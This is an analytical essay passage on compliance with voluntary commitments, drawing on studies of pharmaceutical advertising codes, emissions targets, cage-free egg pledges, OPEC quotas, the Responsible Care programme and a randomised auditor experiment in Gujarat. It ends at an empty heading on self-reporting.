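Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, collected every complaint made to the British and Swedish self-regulatory bodies from 2004 to 2012. The British body received 933 complaints and found 597 cases in breach, or 64 for every 100 complaints. The Swedish bodies received 916 and found 536, or 59 for every 100. Each country averaged more than one breach a week. These figures don't measure the share of all advertisements that broke the code.

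Sweden's records allow a rough estimate of that share. Companies there must send the industry's examiner copies of their printed advertisements, mailings, internet advertisements and films. They sent 4,693 items in 2004 and 2,715 in 2012. If the number fell steadily, they sent about 33,000 over the nine years, or 1.6 recorded breaches per 100 items. Some of the breaches concerned gifts and sponsorship rather than advertisements, which makes the estimate slightly too high. It could also be too low if the examiner missed breaches.

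Even at a breach rate of 1.6%, a company that issues 100 items has about an 80% chance of at least one breach if breaches are independent. Size may therefore help explain why seven companies, all among the world's 17 largest by drug sales, had more than ten serious rulings each. Together they account for 94 of the 211 serious rulings in the two countries. But size doesn't explain why companies repeated conduct they had promised to stop. Nine of 40 serious rulings on diabetes and urology drugs involved a broken undertaking of this kind. Bayer, for instance, claimed in advertising that its impotence drug Levitra worked quickly, despite three successive rulings on such claims.

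The two countries recorded similar numbers of breaches, but they learned of them in different ways.

| Source of complaint | UK (933 complaints) | Sweden (916 complaints) |
|---|---|---|
| Health professionals | 40% | 7% |
| Other drug companies | 26% | 28% |
| Other individuals, including industry employees | 21% | 4% |
| The medicines regulator | 1% | 11% |
| The industry body's own monitoring | 0.2% | 47% |
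| Other sources | 13% | 3% |

The rules in both countries require the industry body to monitor advertising. This monitoring produced 430 of Sweden's 916 complaints, but just two complaints in the UK, where companies send in material only on request. The British body also examined 25 advertisements between 2006 and 2012 and resolved every case privately with the company. The difference in monitoring may partly explain why Sweden, with less than a sixth of the UK's population, recorded nearly as many breaches.

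Monitoring also affects which breaches come to light. An examiner who reads advertisements can spot a misleading claim but can't see what a company's sales staff offer a doctor. Rules on meetings and hospitality came up in 17 of the 100 serious British cases, while none of the 101 serious Swedish cases involved hospitality. In one British case, Bayer followed a 75-minute meeting on erectile dysfunction with a champagne reception and a gourmet dinner. Current and former industry employees made 45 of the British complaints and none of the Swedish ones. Zetterqvist and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that the British body keeps complainants' names secret and the Swedish bodies generally don't.

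Companies that broke the codes paid little. A British company that accepted a ruling paid about €3,600 for each matter in breach. Swedish companies paid from about €4,500 for a simple offence to €15,800 for a serious one, and up to €52,500 if they had broken an earlier undertaking. Between 2009 and 2012 these charges averaged €765,000 a year across the British industry and €447,000 across the Swedish one. That is about €51 for every €1 million of drug sales in the UK and €140 in Sweden. By comparison, American drug companies spend 9% of sales on promotion, or $90,000 for every $1 million, according to one estimate.

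The British body halves the charge for a company that reports its own breach. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, this discount gives a company reason to report only if it expects to be caught at least half the time. The British body regards publicity as its main sanction and announces serious breaches in the professional press. The Swedish bodies could order a company to publish a correction but had never done so.

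Many breaches never reach these records. A company that objects to a rival's advertisement must first try to settle with the rival, and if they succeed, the public never hears of it. The Swedish examiner can also dismiss a minor case without a report if the company stops at once.

The trend over the nine years is unclear. Rulings of breach in Sweden fell by 23%, but the number of items companies submitted fell by 41%, so rulings per item rose by about 30%. Serious rulings had become rarer in both countries by 2012, but in 2013 they rose from one to nine in Sweden and from eight to 15 in the UK. With numbers this small, a few cases can reverse a trend.

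### Emissions targets due in 2020

In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 companies that had promised to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They counted a target as failed if the company's final report showed it incomplete. They found that 633 companies (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. They could find no outcome for the other 320 (31%), which they called "disappeared" firms.

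The failure rate is 8% if all the companies that did not report a result met their targets, 39% if none did, and 12% if they failed as often as the companies that reported. The 12% figure is probably too low, since a company that has met its target has good reason to announce it. Anyone who scores AI companies' promises also has to decide how to count those with no reported outcome.

A target's disappearance isn't necessarily a breach. The Finnish airline Finnair had a target for 2020, but its financial statements did not mention it when that year came, and the airline had instead set targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The 31% therefore includes both targets that companies withdrew and targets they may have met or missed without reporting it.

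Companies that missed their targets seldom drew attention to the failure. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of these 88 companies. In those reports, 26 companies acknowledged that they had not completed the target, and only 16 used words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". None of the 88 issued a press release about the failure, while the researchers found 12 press releases about targets companies had met.

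Journalists covered three of the 88 failures, all of which the companies had already admitted in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of any target that had disappeared. When companies missed their targets, the researchers found no significant change in share prices or trading volumes and no significant harm to environmental ratings. With only 88 failures, they could have missed a small effect. But if the true effect is close to zero, a company risked almost nothing by missing its target, however likely it was that someone would find out.

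Investors seem to notice when companies announce emissions targets. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall afterwards. They fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies whose shares fell furthest went on to cut their emissions more. Investors may expect a credible target to cost money and be able to tell in advance which companies are serious. If so, a missed target may leave the share price unchanged because investors never expected the company to meet it.

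### Cage-free egg pledges

Many food companies have pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date. The Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of 84 animal protection groups, reports more than 3,000 such pledges. The groups press companies to make these pledges, contact them for years afterwards, and publish the names of those that fall behind.

The coalition's 2025 report covers every pledge with a public deadline of 2024 or earlier. Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* gives the number of companies as 1,147. They had fulfilled 92% of the pledges by July 2025. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) gives the figure a year earlier as 89%. The remaining 8% combines companies that were still buying eggs from caged hens with companies that had not reported. For the emissions targets, failures and unknown outcomes together were 39%.

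The 92% includes companies that finished late. When the coalition first counted the pledges due by 2023, companies had fulfilled 89% of them, and that share later rose to 93%. In an online discussion, a reader suggested to Betts, who presented the 2025 result, that the coalition should count the pledges fulfilled by the end of the year they were due. That would measure how many companies kept their pledges as worded.

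The same discussion raised the problem that the share of pledges kept doesn't account for company size. Suppose nine companies each buy 1 million eggs a year and a tenth company buys 91 million. If only the largest company breaks its pledge, 90% of the pledges are kept, but they cover only 9% of the eggs.

A benchmark of 149 large food businesses gives a much less favourable result. FarmingUK's *Global food giants lag behind on animal welfare commitments, report warns* reports that 69% of the companies that use eggs have pledged to eliminate cages, but only 18% have done so completely. So at most about a quarter of the companies with a pledge have fulfilled it. Both results can be right, because the benchmark includes pledges not yet due and covers far fewer companies.

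More than 1,000 further pledges fell due in 2025, and some of the largest companies did not keep theirs everywhere. Ten international companies, including Unilever, Marriott and Kraft Heinz, had promised to buy only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. By November 2026 none had confirmed doing so in Asia, according to *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release on LiveNews.co.nz. Sodexo has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries. Kraft Heinz now limits its commitment to North America and Europe, and Unilever has said it will end its worldwide commitment.

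Some American manufacturers have removed their pledges, including Land O'Lakes, Flowers Foods and HP Hood, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026). Such removals can inflate the fulfilment rate. If 100 companies had dropped their pledges and were missing from the coalition's list of 1,147, counting them as failures would lower the rate from 92% to 85%.

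Some of the progress may be due to law. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that the European Union banned the smallest cages in 2012 and that ten American states have restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. A company that sells only in those states may have had to change its suppliers even without a pledge. The European ban allows larger "enriched" cages, so a company there has to do more than the law requires to keep a cage-free pledge.

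### OPEC's production quotas

Each member of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) promises to limit its oil production, and the members enforce these limits themselves. They agree their quotas by consensus, which gives each of them a veto. Since they are sovereign states, no court or regulator can make them comply. Their record shows what can happen under weak enforcement, but not how often companies break their promises.

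OPEC first assigned quotas in 1982. From then until 2009, its members' total production exceeded their combined quotas 96% of the time, according to monthly figures from the US government's energy statistics agency. All but two members exceeded their own quotas more than 80% of the time. The nine main members produced an average of 10% more than their quotas, an excess of 1.8 million barrels a day. Some of the compliance was unintentional, as when a strike or an accident cut a country's output.

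Changes in OPEC's quotas explained less than 2% of the monthly changes in the nine main members' output, which suggests that members didn't treat the quotas as a guide. A high breach rate alone wouldn't prove that the quotas failed, because OPEC may set them at levels that anticipate cheating, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. If it wanted 27 million barrels a day and expected members to exceed their quotas by 10%, it could set quotas that add up to 24.5 million. Total output could then match the plan even if every member broke its promise.

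According to the Cato Institute (2023), OPEC members still often exceeded their quotas in later years, and OPEC still did not enforce them. The institute concludes that OPEC is more of a political club than an effective cartel.

### Why the rates differ

| Commitment | Number checked | What counted as failure | Failed | Outcome not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British medicines code, 2004-2012 | 933 complaints | A ruling of breach by the industry's own body | 597 cases, or 64 per 100 complaints | Breaches that drew no complaint |
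| Swedish medicines code, 2004-2012 | 916 complaints | A ruling of breach by the industry's own bodies | 536 cases, or 59 per 100 complaints | Breaches that drew no complaint |
| Emissions targets due in 2020 | 1,041 companies | The company reported the target incomplete | 88 (8%) | 320 (31%) |
| Cage-free pledges due by 2024 | Pledges by 1,147 companies | No confirmed fulfilment by July 2025 | 8% at most | Included in the 8% |
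| OPEC quotas, 1982-2009 | Every month with a quota | Total output above the total quota | 96% | None, if the output figures are right |

The medicines figures can't be ranked against the others, because they measure how often a complaint led to a ruling of breach. The Swedish estimate of 1.6 breaches per 100 items is closer to a breach rate, but it is measured per item, not per company.

The last column clearly depends on how easily outsiders can see whether a promise is kept. Outsiders can estimate a country's oil production every month and compare it with its published quota. Emissions figures come from the companies themselves, so when a company stops reporting, researchers have nothing to check. Anyone can see an advertisement, but someone must still judge whether it misleads.

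OPEC's quotas are the easiest of these commitments to check, yet members broke them most often, so being easy to observe does not make a promise likely to be kept. A breach was almost certain to be noticed but carried almost no penalty, and a member could earn money immediately by selling more oil.

Outsiders know when to check a pledge that has a deadline. The cage-free campaigners named restaurant companies that had not reported success within two weeks of the end of 2025. An advertising code has no deadline, so somebody has to watch for breaches all the time. But nearly a third of the emissions targets disappeared even though they had deadlines too, so a deadline seems to be of little use unless somebody checks when it arrives.

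The biggest difference between the emissions targets and the cage-free pledges may be who was checking. Campaign groups kept lists of the cage-free pledges, contacted companies and threatened them with bad publicity. Nobody did this systematically for the emissions targets, and journalists reported only three failures. I think this explains part of the gap, but the comparison isn't controlled, because a company can meet a cage-free pledge by changing its egg suppliers, while cutting emissions may mean replacing factories or aircraft. The campaign groups also have an interest in the result, since a high rate of kept pledges suggests that their campaigns work. They rely largely on what companies report, as the emissions researchers did.

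The hotel company IHG set the same cage-free egg commitment and deadline for its hotels in America and Greater China. LiveNews.co.nz reports that 99.2% of its American hotels met the commitment in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. Campaigners were active in both regions, so much of the difference must come from the supply of cage-free eggs, their price, local laws or the strength of public pressure. The same promise can cost more to keep in one place than in another, and checking compliance does not remove that difference.

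### Whether researchers chose notorious cases

Researchers may find high failure rates because they study industries with bad reputations. The cage-free pledges show how large this bias could be. A researcher who studied only the ten companies that campaigners criticised over Asia would find that none had confirmed keeping its promise there, but the fulfilment rate for the full list of earlier pledges is 92%. The two groups had different deadlines, and the ten had made broader promises than many other companies, but the failure rate clearly depends heavily on which companies a researcher chooses.

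The studies in the table avoid this problem within each set of commitments because they cover all complaints, all pledges due by a certain date, or all months, not only the failures that reached the news. Their results can still be misleading if the researchers chose a notorious regime to study.

That objection is partly fair for OPEC, which already had a reputation for cheating. It doesn't apply to the medicines codes. Zetterqvist and colleagues chose the UK and Sweden partly because industry and regulators had praised them as good examples of self-regulation. Nor does it apply to the emissions study, which selected companies by the date of their targets and found that at least 61% reported success. The samples may even make companies look more reliable than they are. Outsiders can check whether a company has met a public target with a date, so companies that expect to fail can choose vaguer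 promises, which samples like these would leave out.

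## Whether members of voluntary programmes behave better than non-members

Even a complete count of breaches can't show whether a programme changed anyone's conduct. Suppose a programme forbids dumping waste in rivers, and 10 of its 100 members do it anyway. If 30 would have dumped waste without the programme, it stopped 20 of them, but if only 10 would have, it stopped nobody.

Researchers can't observe what members would have done without the programme, so they compare members with similar companies outside it. Non-members can't breach a code they never adopted, so the comparison has to use something measurable in both groups, such as emissions or accidents. It also assumes that the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike, which is doubtful because companies choose whether to join. A programme looks worse than it is if it attracts poor performers, and better if it attracts companies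 that were already clean. *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?* mentions research suggesting that some programmes in industrialised countries achieve little because they mainly attract relatively clean plants.

Much of the evidence comes from Responsible Care, because the federal Toxic Release Inventory covers chemical plants whether or not their owners are members.

### What Responsible Care asked of its members

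*Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces the programme of that name to a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian chemical association wrote in 1979. The association made signing it a condition of membership in 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster. The American association followed in October 1989, after the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry had fallen by about half in a decade.

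American members had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, whose 100-odd practices ranged from emergency planning to the safety of customers who handle chemicals. The pollution code required "ongoing" reductions in waste but did not specify an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. This made the requirement very hard to breach, so a low breach rate would have been almost no guide to how much members polluted.

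The association also knew little about individual members at first, and for most of the 1990s they could neglect the codes at little risk. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that only a consultant saw each company's self-assessment results, and that members had no deadline for implementing the codes. In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began naming companies that lagged behind to a committee of its board. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but by 2000 the association had not expelled anyone.

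### Members were dirtier and improved no faster

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the facilities. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

They then estimated how much a facility of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit in each year, and scored every facility on the difference:

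relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for its size, branch and year

Companies with higher relative emissions were more likely to be members in 1990. Many members had belonged to the association before it adopted the code, so this alone doesn't show that they joined to deflect criticism. But companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 also had higher relative emissions than those that stayed out, which fits adverse selection better. Large companies and well-known ones were also more likely to be members in 1990, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

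After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' annual improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed each company its own underlying rate of improvement. That stricter method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence that members improved more slowly is therefore weak, but neither method produced any evidence that they improved faster.

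The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions. But King and Lenox found that after the programme began, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about two among members. They suggest that the programme turned public pressure on companies outside it. If so, it reduced pollution by those companies but not by its members.

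King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. The same problem arose with drug errors in hospitals, but here it affects the starting level of emissions more than the trend, unless members' reporting also changed over time.

### Correcting for who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. They used instruments, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but affect a plant's pollution only through membership. In their example, regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. This makes joining Responsible Care cheaper for Dow, because it has to cut pollution anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to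 Louisiana.

To see how this helps, take two hypothetical groups of similar plants. Owners in group A face pressure at their other plants, and 60% of group A's plants are in the programme. Owners in group B face no such pressure, and 20% of its plants are in the programme. Average emissions are 104 tonnes in group A and 100 tonnes in group B. If the pressure elsewhere matters only because it leads owners to join, then the extra membership must account for the extra four tonnes:

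effect of membership = (104 − 100) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 10 tonnes per plant

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used instruments that can be used for companies with a single plant, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In an ordinary comparison, pollution per employee was about 20% higher at members' plants. With the instruments, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5% and was not statistically significant, so most of the original gap seems to have come from self-selection. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, which suggests that any reduction due to the programme was probably small.

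The version published in 2013 found greater harm. It covered 3,278 plants over the same years, and toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of progress. For pollution relative to a plant's size, the published estimate was 15.1%, at least three times the early one. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that the average member's plant became cleaner.

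The results depend on assumptions about the instruments that nobody can fully check. One is that events at a company's other plants do not directly change pollution at the plant under study. If Dow's engineers found a cheap way to cut emissions in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, the estimated effect of Responsible Care would wrongly include that improvement and understate any harm. If Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the estimate would wrongly include the resulting increase in pollution.

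Using earlier membership of the association as an instrument requires a different assumption. Companies that joined in the 1980s, for its lobbying or advice, must not have differed from others in any unmeasured way that affected their later pollution. This is debatable, since members were already dirtier in 1990, although Gamper-Rabindran and Finger allowed for each plant's past pollution. They also tested whether their instruments gave consistent answers and found no conflict. But instruments with the same flaw could agree on the same wrong answer, so the test cannot prove that an instrument is valid, as they acknowledge.

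In the early version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also estimated that the programme significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of members' plants. The estimated effect was better at dirtier plants than at cleaner ones, which gives some support to the idea that members put most pressure on the worst performers.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

Responsible Care looks better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same period, 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital. Their main estimate was that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

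*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran on the same research, shows that members' plants had higher uncorrected accident rates than non-members' plants. The claim that the programme helped therefore depends on how many accidents members would have had without it.

| | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, as recorded | 1.12 |
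| Members, as recorded | 1.59 |
| Members without the programme, estimated by matching | About 2.25 |
| Members without the programme, estimated with an instrument | 4.31 |

Matching compares members' plants with non-members' plants that have similar measured characteristics. This method gives an estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented by the programme per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. The 2.25 in the table is the sum of 0.66 and members' recorded rate.

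The main estimate implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. Members tended to own larger plants in more polluting branches of the industry, so some difference is plausible, but a fourfold one is hard to accept without other evidence. The estimate is also statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. Matching gives a more believable figure, though it would understate the benefit if members' plants were more dangerous in ways the data don't capture.

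The instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions subject to strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that had to cut these emissions anyway could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the rules would not have affected accidents directly, because equipment that burns or absorbs waste gases does not prevent a fall or a build-up of pressure. But a company that rebuilds part of a plant to meet an air rule may replace old valves and pipes at the same time. If that happened often, the estimated effect of Responsible Care would include safety gains caused by the air rules.

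If members did improve more on safety than on pollution, the reason may be that they kept the promises that also protected themselves, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest. An accident destroys the company's own property and raises its insurance and legal costs, and workers want to avoid one too. Better safety may need little more than attention from managers. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and since the law did not limit several of the chemicals on the federal list, a company might gain nothing from emitting less of them.

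In Becker's model, a company gains little or nothing from breaking a safety rule of this kind, so it would comply without the threat of a fine. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that it still needs a programme because executives neglect safety even when it benefits the company. Responsible Care required chief executives to sign a safety report every year and face questions from their peers at regional meetings.

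A 1995 study of 16 medium-sized chemical companies, which Nash describes, fits this account. The companies complied most consistently where much of the work fell on other firms. All 16 had begun to audit the firms that transported their chemicals and demanded much more of their distributors. Practices inside the plant varied widely, and some companies said that the programme had changed little.

Members may have kept the safety rules out of self-interest, or because a failure would be so conspicuous. An explosion attracts reporters and inspectors, while a year of routine emissions is just recorded in a federal database. Studies of two outcomes in one industry can't separate these explanations.

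Members also benefited in a way that did not require them to become cleaner. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry formed the programme. Investors may have had good reason to stop blaming the whole industry for one company's failure, or public relations could have persuaded them to stop.

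### Programmes that can exclude members

If dirty companies join a programme because nobody checks them, stricter conditions should change who belongs. Nash's account of other American trade codes gives this some support. The textile industry's code was optional, and only about a third of the trade association's members adopted it. Those that did tended to supply clothing companies such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct and could switch suppliers. The forestry and paper industry made its code a condition of membership, as the chemical industry had, but was more willing to consider expelling members.

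The chemical distributors' association went furthest, terminating the membership of three companies in 1995 because they refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. It later removed nine more for refusing site inspections. Such removals can improve the average conduct of members even if no company changes its behaviour, because some of the worst may be among those removed. But the refusals don't prove that these companies behaved worse, since a small distributor may have found an audit too expensive.

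The best-known standard that outsiders certify is ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization publishes for companies in any industry. It covers a company's procedures for setting environmental goals and checking progress towards them. Like Responsible Care, it sets no limit on emissions.

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reviews research on whether members of voluntary programmes behave better than non-members. Several early studies reported that certified companies reduced waste, but they relied on questionnaires, often answered by managers who had probably helped to choose certification. Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) each used a different method to compare certified and uncertified facilities over time, and both found that certified facilities cut their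 emissions more. But King and colleagues (2005) found no link between certification and lower emissions.

Russo (2009) found that facilities that adopted the standard early had lower emissions, and that emissions fell further the longer a facility stayed certified. The standard may work slowly, or the companies keenest to cut emissions may have signed up first and would have cut them anyway. Pressure from customers makes the second explanation somewhat less likely. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would have to obtain certification, which gave even reluctant companies a strong reason to seek it.

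ISO 14001 has a better record than Responsible Care had in its early years, and outside certification is one possible reason. But the two programmes attracted different companies, and a company is more willing to pay for an audit it expects to pass. A fairer test would compare a single programme's record before and after it introduced certification.

### Responsible Care with outside auditors

Canada's Responsible Care programme introduced outside verification in 1994, and its association asked one company to leave for failing to consult the public. According to Moffet and colleagues, members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. There were few non-members to compare them with, because members accounted for more than 90% of Canada's chemical manufacturing capacity. Other factors, including a government reporting scheme and legal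 limits on some chemicals, also contributed. Moffet and colleagues don't attribute the whole reduction to the programme, though members and outsiders told them that it had helped to spread the cuts beyond a few leading companies.

The American association announced in 2002 that it would require certification. The new system began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete audits of their headquarters and a sample of their plants. Researchers could then compare the change at members' plants with the change elsewhere:

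effect of certification = change at members' plants − change at non-members' plants

Subtracting the change among non-members from the change among members removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. It also removes lasting differences between the groups, including that members polluted more at the start. The result is still valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without certification.

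The answer can depend on whether researchers measure the change in emissions in pounds or in percentages. In a simple comparison in their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues found that members' emissions had fallen by 58,000 pounds per plant more than non-members' emissions, but the percentage changes did not differ significantly. The two measures can give different results because members started with higher emissions. If a member plant that emits 200,000 pounds and a non-member plant that emits 100,000 both halve their emissions, the member cuts 50,000 pounds more, even if certification had no effect.

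Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average, although an earlier draft of the paper contained hints of a benefit in 2009 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same approach to 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either. Serious accidents are rare, so their study could have missed a modest improvement.

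King has taken a more hopeful view. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the association with adding outside verification and a system of discipline in response to his criticism. He also refers to later research which found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. That research was published in 2005, too early to cover most of the audits.

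Changes in the law may have hidden part of what certification achieved. By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Non-members therefore had to do much of what members had promised, which reduced the difference that certification could make.

The auditors checked only that a company had a management system and could demonstrate progress. The programme still set no emissions standard that plants had to meet, so a member could pass the audit and remain one of the dirtiest companies in its branch of the industry.

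## What audits and penalties change

Some auditors, unlike Responsible Care's, measure the conduct itself, but the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. Economists working in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this arrangement distorts what auditors report, and what happens when a regulator changes it.

### Auditors who depend on the plant

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired an audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year to sample waste water and chimney gases. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false readings. Even so, auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements, because plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while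 a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. The other 240 kept the old rules. The new rules made four changes:

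1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. These repeat visits, called backchecks, usually came within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how their readings compared with the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

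Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent backcheckers to some of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, but the backcheckers found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the backchecks fell in that range. A plant reported just under the limit probably attracts less suspicion than one reported far below it.

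The table covers all the pollutants together and follows from the researchers' estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Readings over the limit, according to backchecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Actual violations for each one reported | 2.9 | 1.2 |

Plants under the new rules broke the limits slightly less often than the others, but a regulator with only the auditors' reports would have concluded that they broke them twice as often. False reports of compliance, measured by the gap between the auditors' figures and the backchecks, fell by 81%, from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4.

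Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the change.

### Less pollution but nearly as many breaches

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Among plants not receiving extra inspections in a separate experiment, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network J-PAL, gives this as a fall of 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping these shrinks the estimated effect by between a third and a half. The readings were probably genuine, though, since those plants had long records of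 violations.

Compliance hardly changed. The share of readings within the limit was 57% under the old rules and 60% under the new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, many of which stayed over the limit. A plant that goes from 12 times the limit to six times has halved its pollution but is still in breach, so a study that counted only breaches would have missed most of the benefit.

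The dirtiest plants probably responded most because the regulator was much more likely to threaten them with closure or cut off their electricity. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore made little difference to a plant that was slightly over the limit, but they exposed the worst polluters to penalties that could shut them down.

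The Gujarat experiment is only a partial guide to voluntary commitments, because the pollution limits were law and about one plant in ten had had its utilities cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. An industry association can copy the way Gujarat assigned and paid its auditors, but it can't switch off a member's power. The improvement in reporting may therefore be easier to reproduce in a voluntary scheme than the fall in emissions.

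About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in the first year, even under the threat of closure. Among the plants that did file, the estimated fall in pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues say this suggests that the dirtiest of the plants under the old rules were avoiding audits altogether.

### Why no single change gets the credit

Each plant under the new rules received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much any one of them contributed. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. A reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business if plants could choose who audited them. Auditors who were paid more could go on inventing readings if nobody checked their work.

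Higher pay alone is unlikely to have produced honest reports. Doing the work properly cost an audit firm an estimated 26,000 rupees more per plant, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old average. A typical auditor would have made more money by taking the fee and skipping the samples.

There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus led auditors to report more pollution. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. There was no similar jump under the old rules. But the researchers had also reallocated the auditors at that point, and the number of audit firms working under the new rules had risen from 18 to 27. New auditors might have reported higher readings even without the bonus.

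The evidence on backchecks is more tentative. When backcheckers first visited plants under the old rules, auditors became more accurate if one of their readings there had recently been checked, even though the plants still chose and paid them. If that result is right, checking auditors' work can make them more honest even when they depend on their clients.

Gujarat later adopted part of the package. The regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment. 3ie's list of changes does not include the accuracy bonus. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits which plant.

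India's 2025 national rules are less clear about who pays. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire auditors or regulators can assign them, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes a randomised selection process. Both accounts could be right if the random selection covers only audits that regulators commission. The rules also forbid auditors from having other financial ties to the companies they audit, but a company that hires its own auditor can still switch to another after a bad report.

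### Companies that report their own violations

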